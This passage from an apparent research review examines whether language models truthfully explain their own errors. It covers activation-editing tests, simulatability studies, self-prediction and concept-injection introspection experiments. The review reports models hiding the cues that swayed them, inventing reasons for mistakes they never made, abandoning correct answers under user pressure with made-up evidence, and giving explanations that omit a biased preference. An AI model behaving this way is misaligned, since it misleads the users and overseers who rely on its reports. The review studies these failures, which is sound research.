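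When Eftekharizadeh applied it to the explanation, the results were not evidence that the top 24 components carried the cue. These components at first had 2.42 times the effect of the random ones, which looked like the same kind of localisation. On a separate set of questions, however, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the required minimum of 2, and the effect was too small compared with its variation between questions. A component may also matter to an explanation simply because it matters to all fluent writing.

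To test transport, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that began the explanation, then measured how much the probabilities for the explanation's first word changed. The change was 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the change produced by rewriting the cue to name another wrong option. This seems to suggest that information from the decision had reached the explanation.

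The control copied activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option. If the explanation depended on the expert's choice, the two sets of activations should have had different effects, but the second set produced a change of 0.189, almost exactly the same as the first. The cause was a misalignment in the procedure, which had inserted activations from the cue's tokens at the positions of other words.

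Eftekharizadeh corrected this by comparing the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length. The difference between the two experts' choices was then −0.0017, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022. That rules out a large effect but not one of a few per cent. In another control, the expert recommended an option that did not exist. Activations from those runs had a general effect about ten times as large as in the corrected comparison, but the effect again did not detectably depend on which cue the run contained.

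### A direction for the expert's choice

The recovery test came closest to a positive result. Eftekharizadeh ran each question twice, with the expert naming a different wrong option each time, and calculated how the activations differed. These differences were used to estimate a direction for each change, such as from "the expert chose B" to "the expert chose D". In the three main models, the directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation in the differences on questions not used to estimate them. The activations therefore contained clear information about which option the expert had named.

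That is unsurprising, since the expert's sentence was in the prompt, and it does not mean that the explanation used the information. To test for use, Eftekharizadeh edited the activations at the last token before the answer, which the explanation can read through attention. One edit erased the direction. If h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length one, erasing it replaces

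h with h − (h · v)v

where h · v is the amount of the direction present in h. The other edit replaced that amount with the amount present when the expert named the other option.

The controls for each edit were a random direction with the same statistical spread as the model's activations and a scrambled direction, estimated by the same procedure after the options in each question were randomly relabelled. The cue direction passed only if its effect was distinguishable from zero and the control reproduced less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The control's own effect also had to be small on the scale described above. Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules before examining the test data.

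| Model | Clearest effect of editing the cue direction, as a share of the effect of changing the cue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None detected | Not established |
| Qwen3-8B | About 0.01%, when replaced | Not established; most comparisons with the controls failed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28%, when erased | Not established; the scrambled direction reproduced most of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05%, when replaced | Passed, with unequal edits |

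The results for Llama-3.2-3B show why the choice of control matters. Erasing the cue direction had a larger effect than erasing the random direction in all three repetitions, and many studies would have made only that comparison. But erasing the scrambled direction produced 61% to 76% of the cue direction's effect, although its labels contained no information about which option the expert had named. The edits were of similar size, so a larger disturbance does not explain the result.

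However, the scrambled direction may be too strict a control, because it is still a mixture of the changes in activations caused by changing the expert's choice. Erasing it could remove some real information about that choice, and part of the 61% to 76% would then be a cue effect too. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges a different imperfection, that random relabelling changes which pairs of options the procedure compares, and calls the control a stress test that does not isolate the identity of the cue. The result is a good reason not to accept the claim of causal access for this model, but it doesn't refute it.

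### The one pass

Eftekharizadeh added Llama-3.2-1B after the other three models and applied the same rules to it. Replacing the cue direction shifted the explanation's first-word probabilities towards what they would have been if the expert had named the other option. The scrambled direction produced an estimated 16% to 23% of this effect, and the random direction produced an estimated 1% to 4%. The model met every condition for replacement in all three repetitions.

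However, replacing the cue direction changed the activations nearly three times as much as replacing the scrambled direction, and about twelve times as much as replacing the random one. A larger edit might have a larger effect regardless of the information it carries. Erasing the directions gave a fairer comparison because those edits were similar in size, and erasing the cue direction had no detectable effect in the final test.

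Another difficulty affects all four models. The prompt always presented X as the model's answer, so when the expert's choice changed from X to another option, the expert also went from agreeing with that answer to disagreeing with it. An explanation that responds to this change might be responding to the disagreement rather than to the option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh therefore reports the pass together with both alternative explanations.

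These experiments did not establish whether there was causal access. A failed test shows only that one type of edit, at one place in the network and at one strength, produced no convincing evidence of it. The explanation might depend on a different representation of the cue, or on one spread over several tokens. The model could also use the expert's sentence directly when it generates the explanation, because the recovery test edited the activations at a single later token and left those at the sentence itself unchanged. That alone could account for effects of less than 1%.

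The edits also rarely changed the explanation the model wrote. The software always chose the most probable next token, so a small change in probabilities usually left the text identical. A user would normally not see even the effect in Llama-3.2-1B.

### From planted cues to ordinary errors

Eftekharizadeh tested models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, far smaller than today's leading assistants. The results of the hint studies vary so much between models that the low rates of disclosure may not apply to those assistants. Most of the questions also required reasoning about information in the prompt, and a wrong answer to a logic puzzle differs from a wrong date recalled from training. MMLU contains more factual questions, but the studies that used it mainly examined chains of thought.

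The prompt also asked the models why they had chosen X without telling them that X was wrong. A user who asks for the cause of an error usually supplies a correction, which might make a model more likely to blame the expert. It might also make the model blame an expert who had no influence. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter could correct the model on questions where the expert's sentence had changed its answer, and on questions where it had made the same error without the sentence, which would be added only after the answer. If the model blamed the expert equally often in both groups, its explanation would not depend on what had caused the error.

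A planted cue should be one of the easiest causes for a model to report, since it is still in the text when the model explains itself. A careful reader could name it without access to the model's internals. If a model omits such an obvious influence, we have reason to doubt its account of less visible ones. The omission is not conclusive, because people answering test questions conventionally argue from the question and not from someone else's opinion, and that convention could explain some of the omissions. The convention would not apply in the same way to a cause such as a mistaken association in the weights.

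Researchers can sometimes identify a natural cause by editing the prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model search other models' responses for unexpected behaviour and run 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B made a factual error about the values a short program's function would return when called with 10 and 2. It gave the range as 2 to 9, but the actual range was 2 to 11. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code used "max" as the number of possible values rather than the largest value.

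Gemma made the error in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". The explanation "I was misled by the names" would therefore be well supported, and far more informative than "I was pattern-matching". Karvonen and colleagues still treat the written explanations from such investigations as possibly incomplete and rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They also use those edits to test whether an explanation helps predict a model's behaviour.

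This method works when changing the prompt can remove the cause, but some causes are in the weights. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case from an earlier study in which a model kept stating a wrong answer even though its own reasoning had reached the right one. That study traced the error to training, where the model had memorised the problem with an incorrect answer. Because the cause was not in the prompt, the model could not have found it by rereading the prompt.

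An experimenter could also plant a cause of this kind. They would train one copy of a model on documents that say the Suez Canal opened in 1859, and another copy on documents with the right date. They would then show both copies a conversation in which the assistant had answered 1859 and ask why. Only the first copy could truthfully blame false dates in the documents it was trained on. If both copies gave that explanation equally often, the planted cause would have had no effect on their explanations.

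## Whether explanations predict what a model does next

When researchers plant a cue, they know what cause to look for in the model's explanation. The cause of most errors is unknown, but people can still test an explanation by checking whether the model's other answers fit it. Suppose the assistant explains its Suez error by writing that it confuses the year a canal's construction began with the year the canal opened. It should then say that the Kiel Canal opened in 1887, when construction began, instead of 1895. If it answers 1895 and gets other canals right too, the explanation was wrong or at least too broad. This test can't support or refute an explanation like "My training data was incomplete", because that doesn't predict any particular answer about the Kiel Canal.

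Simulatability is the degree to which explanations let someone predict a model's outputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the predictor reads a question and the model's explanation, then predicts the model's answer. This is often easy because the explanation reveals the answer. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees the question, the answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question.

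A predictor may be good at guessing what a model will do next even without the model's explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it, and scores the explanation only on the improvement.

### Consistency between outputs

These tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, not the network's internals. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations are faithful. A faithful explanation has to pass, but an unfaithful one might pass too, because one part of the network could produce the answer while a different part produces an explanation that happens to agree with it.

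Eight existing tests of faithfulness gave widely different results when run on 11 open models. One test inserts words that change the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions them. On a task about statements that defy common sense, it rated 86% of the explanations from Llama 2 7B's chat version as faithful. Another test turns the reasons in the explanation into a new question and checks whether the answer stays the same. It rated only 19% of the model's explanations on that task as faithful. On a different task, the much older GPT-2 scored 100% on two tests of its chain of thought and 0% on three others. GPT-2 did not respond to the changes in its input, which some tests count as a pass and others as a failure.

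Such disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single score. Parcalabescu and Frank's broader objection is weaker against explanations that can be tested by changing the question. If a model explains a diagnosis by the patient's age, and changing only the age consistently changes the diagnosis across runs, then age affected the diagnosis, wherever in the network the explanation came from. The objection is strongest against explanations that cite an internal state or process, such as overconfidence or a slip between two internal steps, because no change to the question directly tests a claim like "I was unsure of the date but gave it anyway."

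A failed prediction can also mislead. If a patient has two symptoms that are each sufficient for the diagnosis, removing one from the description leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model relied on both.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that comes somewhat closer to the process. They hide different combinations of words in the prompt to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer and how much to the explanation, then compare the two patterns. A score of 1 means the patterns match. For explanations written after the answer, the models' averages on the three main tasks ranged from −0.19 to 0.25. The researchers acknowledge that this, too, measures consistency. A low score also need not mean that an explanation is unfaithful, because a good explanation of the Suez error would draw on the user's correction, which the model had not seen when it answered.

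### The smallest change that would alter a decision

A model can also state what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models for such statements. In one task, a model was given a house's floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and judged whether the house was worth more than $1.5 million. The model then had to revise these details so that its answer would have been the opposite. The researchers showed the revised details to the same model in a new conversation to see whether its answer changed.

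The other two tasks concerned incomes and heart disease. Each of the three tasks had only 1,600 to 1,936 possible descriptions, so the researchers asked each model about all of them. They then knew the smallest change that would have reversed each decision.

When the models could revise the description freely, they nearly always reversed the decision, but they changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. Almost any method of pricing houses would value that house above $1.5 million, so we can learn little from o3's revision about its own method.

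When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the share of revisions that reversed the decision fell from 97% to 36%. Across the three tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change 14.9% of the time on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Inconsistent answers do not explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its unsuccessful revisions failed every time. Poor arithmetic does not explain them either, at least for o3, which always identified the closest of four houses when asked to. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought by a version of DeepSeek-R1, in which the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model would decide. Instructing it to predict its own behavior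 raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Finding an exact threshold is harder than naming a cause. A model can correctly write that the number of bathrooms mattered without being able to predict whether a third one would have been enough. "With a third bathroom I would have said yes" is a claim about the model's behaviour, and most such claims were false when the models had to keep their changes small. Models can make similar claims about factual errors, such as "If you had asked when ships first used the canal, I would have said 1869." A user can check this claim by asking the question in a new conversation.

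### When explanations help a predictor

Explanations are more helpful when someone only has to predict the model's answer to a similar question. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions described a person and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Others were moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit.

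The researchers paired each question with a similar one from the same dataset, usually a real case that differed in one or two details. Five models acted as predictors. For each of the 7,000 pairs, they predicted the tested model's second answer, once with its explanation of the first answer and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

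For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is the share of wrong predictions that the explanations removed, here about 35% (9.55 ÷ 27.5). A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate. All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B.

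No explanation could have produced a gain of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. A predictor that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations.

Results also varied by subject. The average gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Both choices fit a preference for sparing women, which GPT-5.2 did not mention in its explanation.

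Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. About 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, with the highest rates in the smallest models. Some of these explanations may have been truthful, since a model that answers inconsistently will sometimes contradict a truthful explanation of its first answer.

### How much depends on who explains

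An explanation can improve predictions without being faithful. Among the pairs where the answer stayed the same, the predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations, depending on the predictor, and in 12% to 20% with them. An explanation could reduce these errors by making the first answer look well founded, even if it named the wrong causes.

The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This second model had no access to the first model's computation.

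| Models explained | Gain from their own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behavior more than another model's explanations did. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is small. Another model's explanations gave roughly nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit came from having a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

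Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged access. That seems right, but a model can have such access, and explain its answer faithfully, without introspection. A model that has learned to treat age as the main risk factor for heart disease will tend both to base its answers on age and to cite age when explaining them, because the same weights produce both. The researchers also varied whether the model wrote its answer or its explanation first, so some explanations may have shaped the answers.

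A test of self-prediction found no comparable advantage. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured rates. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. When they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation with their own behaviour was 0.28. A model's behaviour had a higher correlation, 0.35, with the predictions other models made about themselves.

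These results can both be right, because predicting how often a model will yield to a user on biology questions is a different task from explaining an answer already written. But Blandfort and Pawar's result makes it more likely that much of what a model writes about itself is general knowledge about AI assistants.

The favourable result may not extend to unusual errors. Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to search for unexpected behaviour, such as the mistake over the misleading names "max" and "min", and ran a similar prediction test. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the predictions of any of five models, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers suggest that the type of task may explain why their result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues. The considerations a model would be expected to mention on a question about heart disease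 are often the ones that affect its answer, but an ordinary account of a task is less likely to include the cause of strange behaviour.

Explanations may also be less useful for predicting a model's answers to factual questions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* cites a 2025 study in which explanations helped predictors more on tasks that required skill than on those that required knowledge. This makes sense, because an explanation of a calculation describes a method that applies to the next calculation, but the reason a model has the wrong year for one canal may not help predict its answer for any other.

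### A model that names its own stereotype

No model in these prediction tests learned that its answer was wrong before explaining it. Lee's age-matching study is rare in that models gave their reasons after learning the correct answers. The texts in that study were answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old called happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations", the 28-year-old mentioned a full belly and a car, and the 45-year-old season tickets for ice hockey.

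Lee doubts that DeepSeek V4's self-criticism reflects how it reached its answers. We can test this by treating the model's explanation as a prediction. If DeepSeek V4 took formal writing as a sign of age, it should attribute the teenager's text to an adult in other sessions too. In the plain version of the task, it did so in 38 of 42 sessions, compared with the 28 expected from guessing. The errors fit this stereotype, so the model's explanation may well have been right.

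| Model | Accuracy in the plain version | Teenager's text given to an adult | Explanations containing "stereotyp-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 3 of 36 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 5 of 17 | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 20 of 40 | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 34 of 42 | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 34 of 42 | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 38 of 42 | 68 of 114 |

Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o misjudged the teenager's text nearly as often as DeepSeek V4 but hardly ever mentioned stereotypes. If stereotyping caused the errors in all three, DeepSeek V4 explained its errors best, despite its confidence and poor accuracy. Among the five models other than DeepSeek V4, the more accurate ones mentioned stereotypes more often. The finding that models that name a bias don't necessarily judge better therefore depends on DeepSeek V4 alone, though it is still a reason not to trust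 a model more because it criticises itself well.

The word count is a crude measure because a program searched only for the letters "stereotyp". It counted an explanation that blamed a stereotype the same as one that denied using any, and it would have missed an explanation such as "I assumed that formal writing meant an older writer". The count also includes sessions in which the model had matched every text correctly.

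The labels described a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, so they varied in sex as well as age. DeepSeek V4 attributed the teenager's text to the woman 25 times and to the older man 13 times. A stereotype about how women write could also have contributed, in which case an explanation that mentioned only age would be incomplete. Swapping the sexes on the labels would separate the effect of sex from that of age.

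Lee proposes revealing the writers' ages and then showing the model the same texts in a new order, to see whether the explanation changes its behaviour. But the model could then copy the ages it had just been given. New texts by other writers would make a better test. If the explanation is right, DeepSeek V4 should misjudge the ages of other teenagers who write formally and do better with those who write casually.

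### Reasons for errors that never happened

A user can also tell a model that a correct answer was wrong. If the model then explains its "error", the explanation must be a confabulation, like ChatGPT's explanation for the radish advice it had never given.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, ran a close version of the experiment on a large scale. They gave three reasoning models questions about images. Whenever a model answered correctly, they replied with something like "No, that's incorrect. Please verify your answer." Average accuracy fell from 73.2% to 47.6% for o4-mini, from 67.8% to 41.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 69.3% to 40.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models abandoned between 35% and 42% of their correct answers.

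The models often supported their new answers with invented evidence. In one example, a model correctly counted four people wearing hats, then changed its count to five and gave a rationale that did not match the picture. But a false argument for a new answer is not necessarily a false explanation of the earlier mistake. The researchers did not record the reasons the models gave for their supposed mistakes.

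Models can find imaginary faults in their answers even when nobody tells them they are wrong. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of problems in materials science, five models reviewed and revised their own answers, turning 342 right answers into wrong ones. In 69.6% of these cases, the main cause was that the model had identified a nonexistent problem. The models had to work out the supposed errors for themselves, so they were not merely agreeing with a user.

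Models resist some false claims about their past behaviour. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better of two responses, then thanked them for choosing the other one and asked why it was stronger. When a model's original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 criticised one response as "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it as focused and clear after the false claim.

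Much of this resistance depended on the reasoning in the first reply. When that reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still noticed nearly every time. People did worse on a similar task. When Wu secretly swapped the response they had chosen, they failed to notice 91% of the time, although the page no longer showed both responses. Explicit pressure to change their choice affected the models much more than a false record did, and the typical model gave way about 91% of the time. A user who insists that a correct answer is wrong may therefore get agreement even from a model that still has access to its reasoning.

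Models can give equally groundless reasons for decisions they never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to choose secretly from ten options. The models had made no hidden choice at that point, and their later answers were spread across all ten. Once a model had named an option, its explanation matched that option. When the researchers instead wrote a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, the models gave that reason. A model asked to explain a choice may therefore invent a reason if the text doesn't already contain one.

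Knowing the outcome can also shape an explanation in other ways. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked models to write the reasoning that might lead a student to a given wrong answer. In one case, the model correctly derived 18, then made an unjustified change to the calculation to reach the required 36. A model asked why it answered 1859 is in a similar position, because it has both the wrong answer and the right one and only needs to connect them.

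If a model invents reasons for errors it didn't make, that would not prove it also invents its reasons for real errors. Researchers could compare the two cases by telling a model it was wrong after both correct and incorrect answers, then asking readers who don't know which answers were correct to sort the reasons it gives. If the model cites a misread question or a confused date equally often in both cases, those reasons carry no information about whether an error occurred. If it defends its correct answers and gives reasons only for real errors, it can at least tell the two apart, but researchers would still need to test whether those reasons predict its answers to changed questions.

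## Whether models can report their internal states

Researchers can sometimes check a model's account of how it reached an answer against a trace of what the network did. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the Karpathy error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. The model answered 95 and, when asked how, described the method that schools teach: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

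The circuit instead used two groups of features in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other looked up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The answer, 95, was the number that fitted both results. The model had learned to add by predicting totals. It had learned to describe addition from text in which people explain how they do it, and nothing in its training required that description to match its own method.

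Haiku's answer was correct, so in this example it misdescribed its method but did not misexplain an error. The example does suggest how a model could misexplain one. If Haiku had answered 85, almost anyone would have believed the explanation "I forgot to carry the 1." But the circuit never carries, and since the last digit would be right, the error would more likely have come from the rough estimate.

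A model's wrong description of how it did one sum doesn't show that models can never report on their own processing. A model introspects when its report on an internal state is accurate because the report depends on that state. Researchers have looked for introspection mainly by asking models to predict their own behaviour, and by altering models' activations and asking them whether they can detect the change.

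### Predicting one's own answers

If a model has information about itself that others lack, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on examples of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) with hypothetical questions. For example, they gave a model the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be, or gave it a number sequence and asked whether the next number it wrote would be odd or even. The model had to answer without a chain of thought. The researchers then gave it the real task in a separate conversation and checked whether its prediction was right.

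At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of text that were not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models to predict the same behaviour, to see whether they could do as well. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, though GPT-4o was the more capable model and was trained on just as many examples. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions still matched what it did. The models could not predict properties of longer outputs such as stories.

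Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict properties of its own answers by simulating itself. It would compute the start of its answer internally and then read off the property. Another model can't do the same because it has different weights. But simulation gives a model access only to its answer and not to the causes, so it could correctly predict that it would answer 1859 and still have no information about why.

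Newer models can report some of their internal states without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models, for instance, to predict the fifth word of a reply they had not yet written, or to identify which of several paraphrased questions had produced a given reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance would produce about 2% of the time.

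Naphade and colleagues also report that when GPT-5.2 was asked, without a chain of thought, what it would eventually choose in an ethical dilemma, its answers were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than when it answered the dilemma immediately. They take this as proof that the model has latent access to its later behaviour. A more mundane explanation is that asking about an eventual choice made the model treat the dilemma more carefully. Their measurements on Qwen3-32B suggest this, since the question spread the model's attention more widely over the text of the dilemma.

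Naphade and colleagues distinguish policy introspection, which concerns what a model will do, from mechanistic introspection, which also concerns its parameters, activations and circuits. They tested only policy introspection. Most explanations of a factual error require mechanistic introspection, which they describe as very limited even in large models.

### A model is most similar to itself

A model may also beat an outsider at predicting its behaviour merely because the outsider is so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that allows for this. They used grammar, because an experimenter can measure a model's grammatical preferences without asking about them. Given two sentences that differ in one feature, the preference is

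direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence. The researchers also showed the model both sentences, asked which was better English, and measured

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2")

averaged over both orders of the sentences. They used other wordings as well, including some that asked about one sentence at a time.

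If a model has privileged access to its internal states, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-twin. Several of the 21 open models differed only in their initial random weights. A model's stated preferences matched the direct preferences of these twins about as well as its own. After controlling for how similar two models were, the researchers detected no better match when the stated and direct preferences came from the same model. A second experiment, on next-word prediction, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

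All of the models identified the grammatical sentence more often than chance by both methods, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the question. Yet the two methods agreed only weakly on individual sentences, with a score of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

This identifies a comparison missing from Binder and colleagues' main test, but it doesn't refute their findings, because they fine-tuned their models first and asked about different things. GPT-4o differs from Llama in its training data, design and size, so a second Llama trained from different random initial weights would have been much harder to beat. Naphade and colleagues didn't make this comparison either.

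### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but would call this self-modelling and reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. To test for such access, Lindsey used a four-step procedure called concept injection, which inserts the representation of a concept into a model's activations and then asks the model about it.

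1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern, v, that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, replace the activations h at one layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Start just before the question and continue through the reply.
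4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that had already mentioned the concept could infer the injection from its own output. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied any injection, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

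Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released Claude models never reported an injection in 100 trials. A "yes" was therefore much more informative than a "no". If half the trials contain an injection and the model reports a fifth of those, a "no" lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

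Lindsey tested whether the injection pushed the model towards "yes" whatever the question, by asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Random patterns were also much less effective than concepts. They needed a strength comparable to 8, whereas 2 was enough for concepts, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100 of them.

Lindsey sets four criteria for an introspective report. It must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the internal state had been different. If a model writes "I am a transformer" because training taught it the phrase, the report is accurate but not grounded. The state must also influence the report internally, rather than through text the model has already written and can read. Finally, the model must have represented the fact that it was in that state before putting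 it into words. Lindsey found only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

Even successful replies contained details that nobody could check. Opus 4.1 described an injected thought about shouting as "overly intense", which may be embellishment. The model also needed to be told what to look for. When Lindsey injected concepts without explaining the experiment and asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

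### "Apple"

A model can correctly name an injected concept without detecting it. For example, adding a pattern for bread to the activations makes a model more likely to write about bread in any case. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that this effect usually explains the correct names, and that the model detects only that something is odd.

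They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when nothing was injected, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should instead have been near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

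The timing also fits this account. In the settings the researchers examined, Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came as late as word 43. The longer the injection continued, the more chance it had to push the right word into the text. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped injecting at the end of the question, Qwen still reported injections nearly as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.

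Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people really detect that something has happened but then invent a story about what it was. Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that these models seem able to introspect.

The study's controls leave some doubt about the detection. At one of the settings where detection worked best, injecting a concept also led Qwen to claim in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections more often than it made either of these claims, so a general readiness to agree with strange suggestions explains only part of the result at that setting. At many other layers, though, it was as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

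### Tampering or text

If a model detects only that something is unusual, it may not be able to tell an altered activation from an odd sentence in the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tested this with a "gaslight" condition, which left the activations unchanged but added an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X", where X was a concept, before the usual question.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and many detected injections. They also classified many of the gaslight trials as injections, but that is weak evidence by itself, because an order to be obsessed with bread could fairly be called a thought planted from outside, and the models had no better option. When the researchers added a third option, that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that its activations had been tampered with, while Qwen mostly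 answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options and failed with three.

The researchers couldn't run the test on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic has access to its activations. They conclude that success in Lindsey's version of the test is not sufficient evidence of introspection, but they don't conclude that models are unable to introspect.

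The same paper re-examines a 2025 experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label more. The model did well, which seemed to require access to those activations, but a simple classifier that received only the network's initial encoding of the words did at least as well. When the researchers defined the groups by a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label, so it had probably been classifying the sentences themselves rather than reading its activations.

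### How detection works

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). They found that the model has features that promote the answer "No" by default, much as "can't answer" features make Claude 3.5 Haiku abstain by default. An injected concept activates many weak features in the layers just after the injection, and together these suppress the "No" features. When the researchers set the "No" features back to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

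Gemma needed further training after pretraining to tell injections apart from normal trials. Before that, it reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. Further training may also hide this ability. In tests with a weaker injection, removing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

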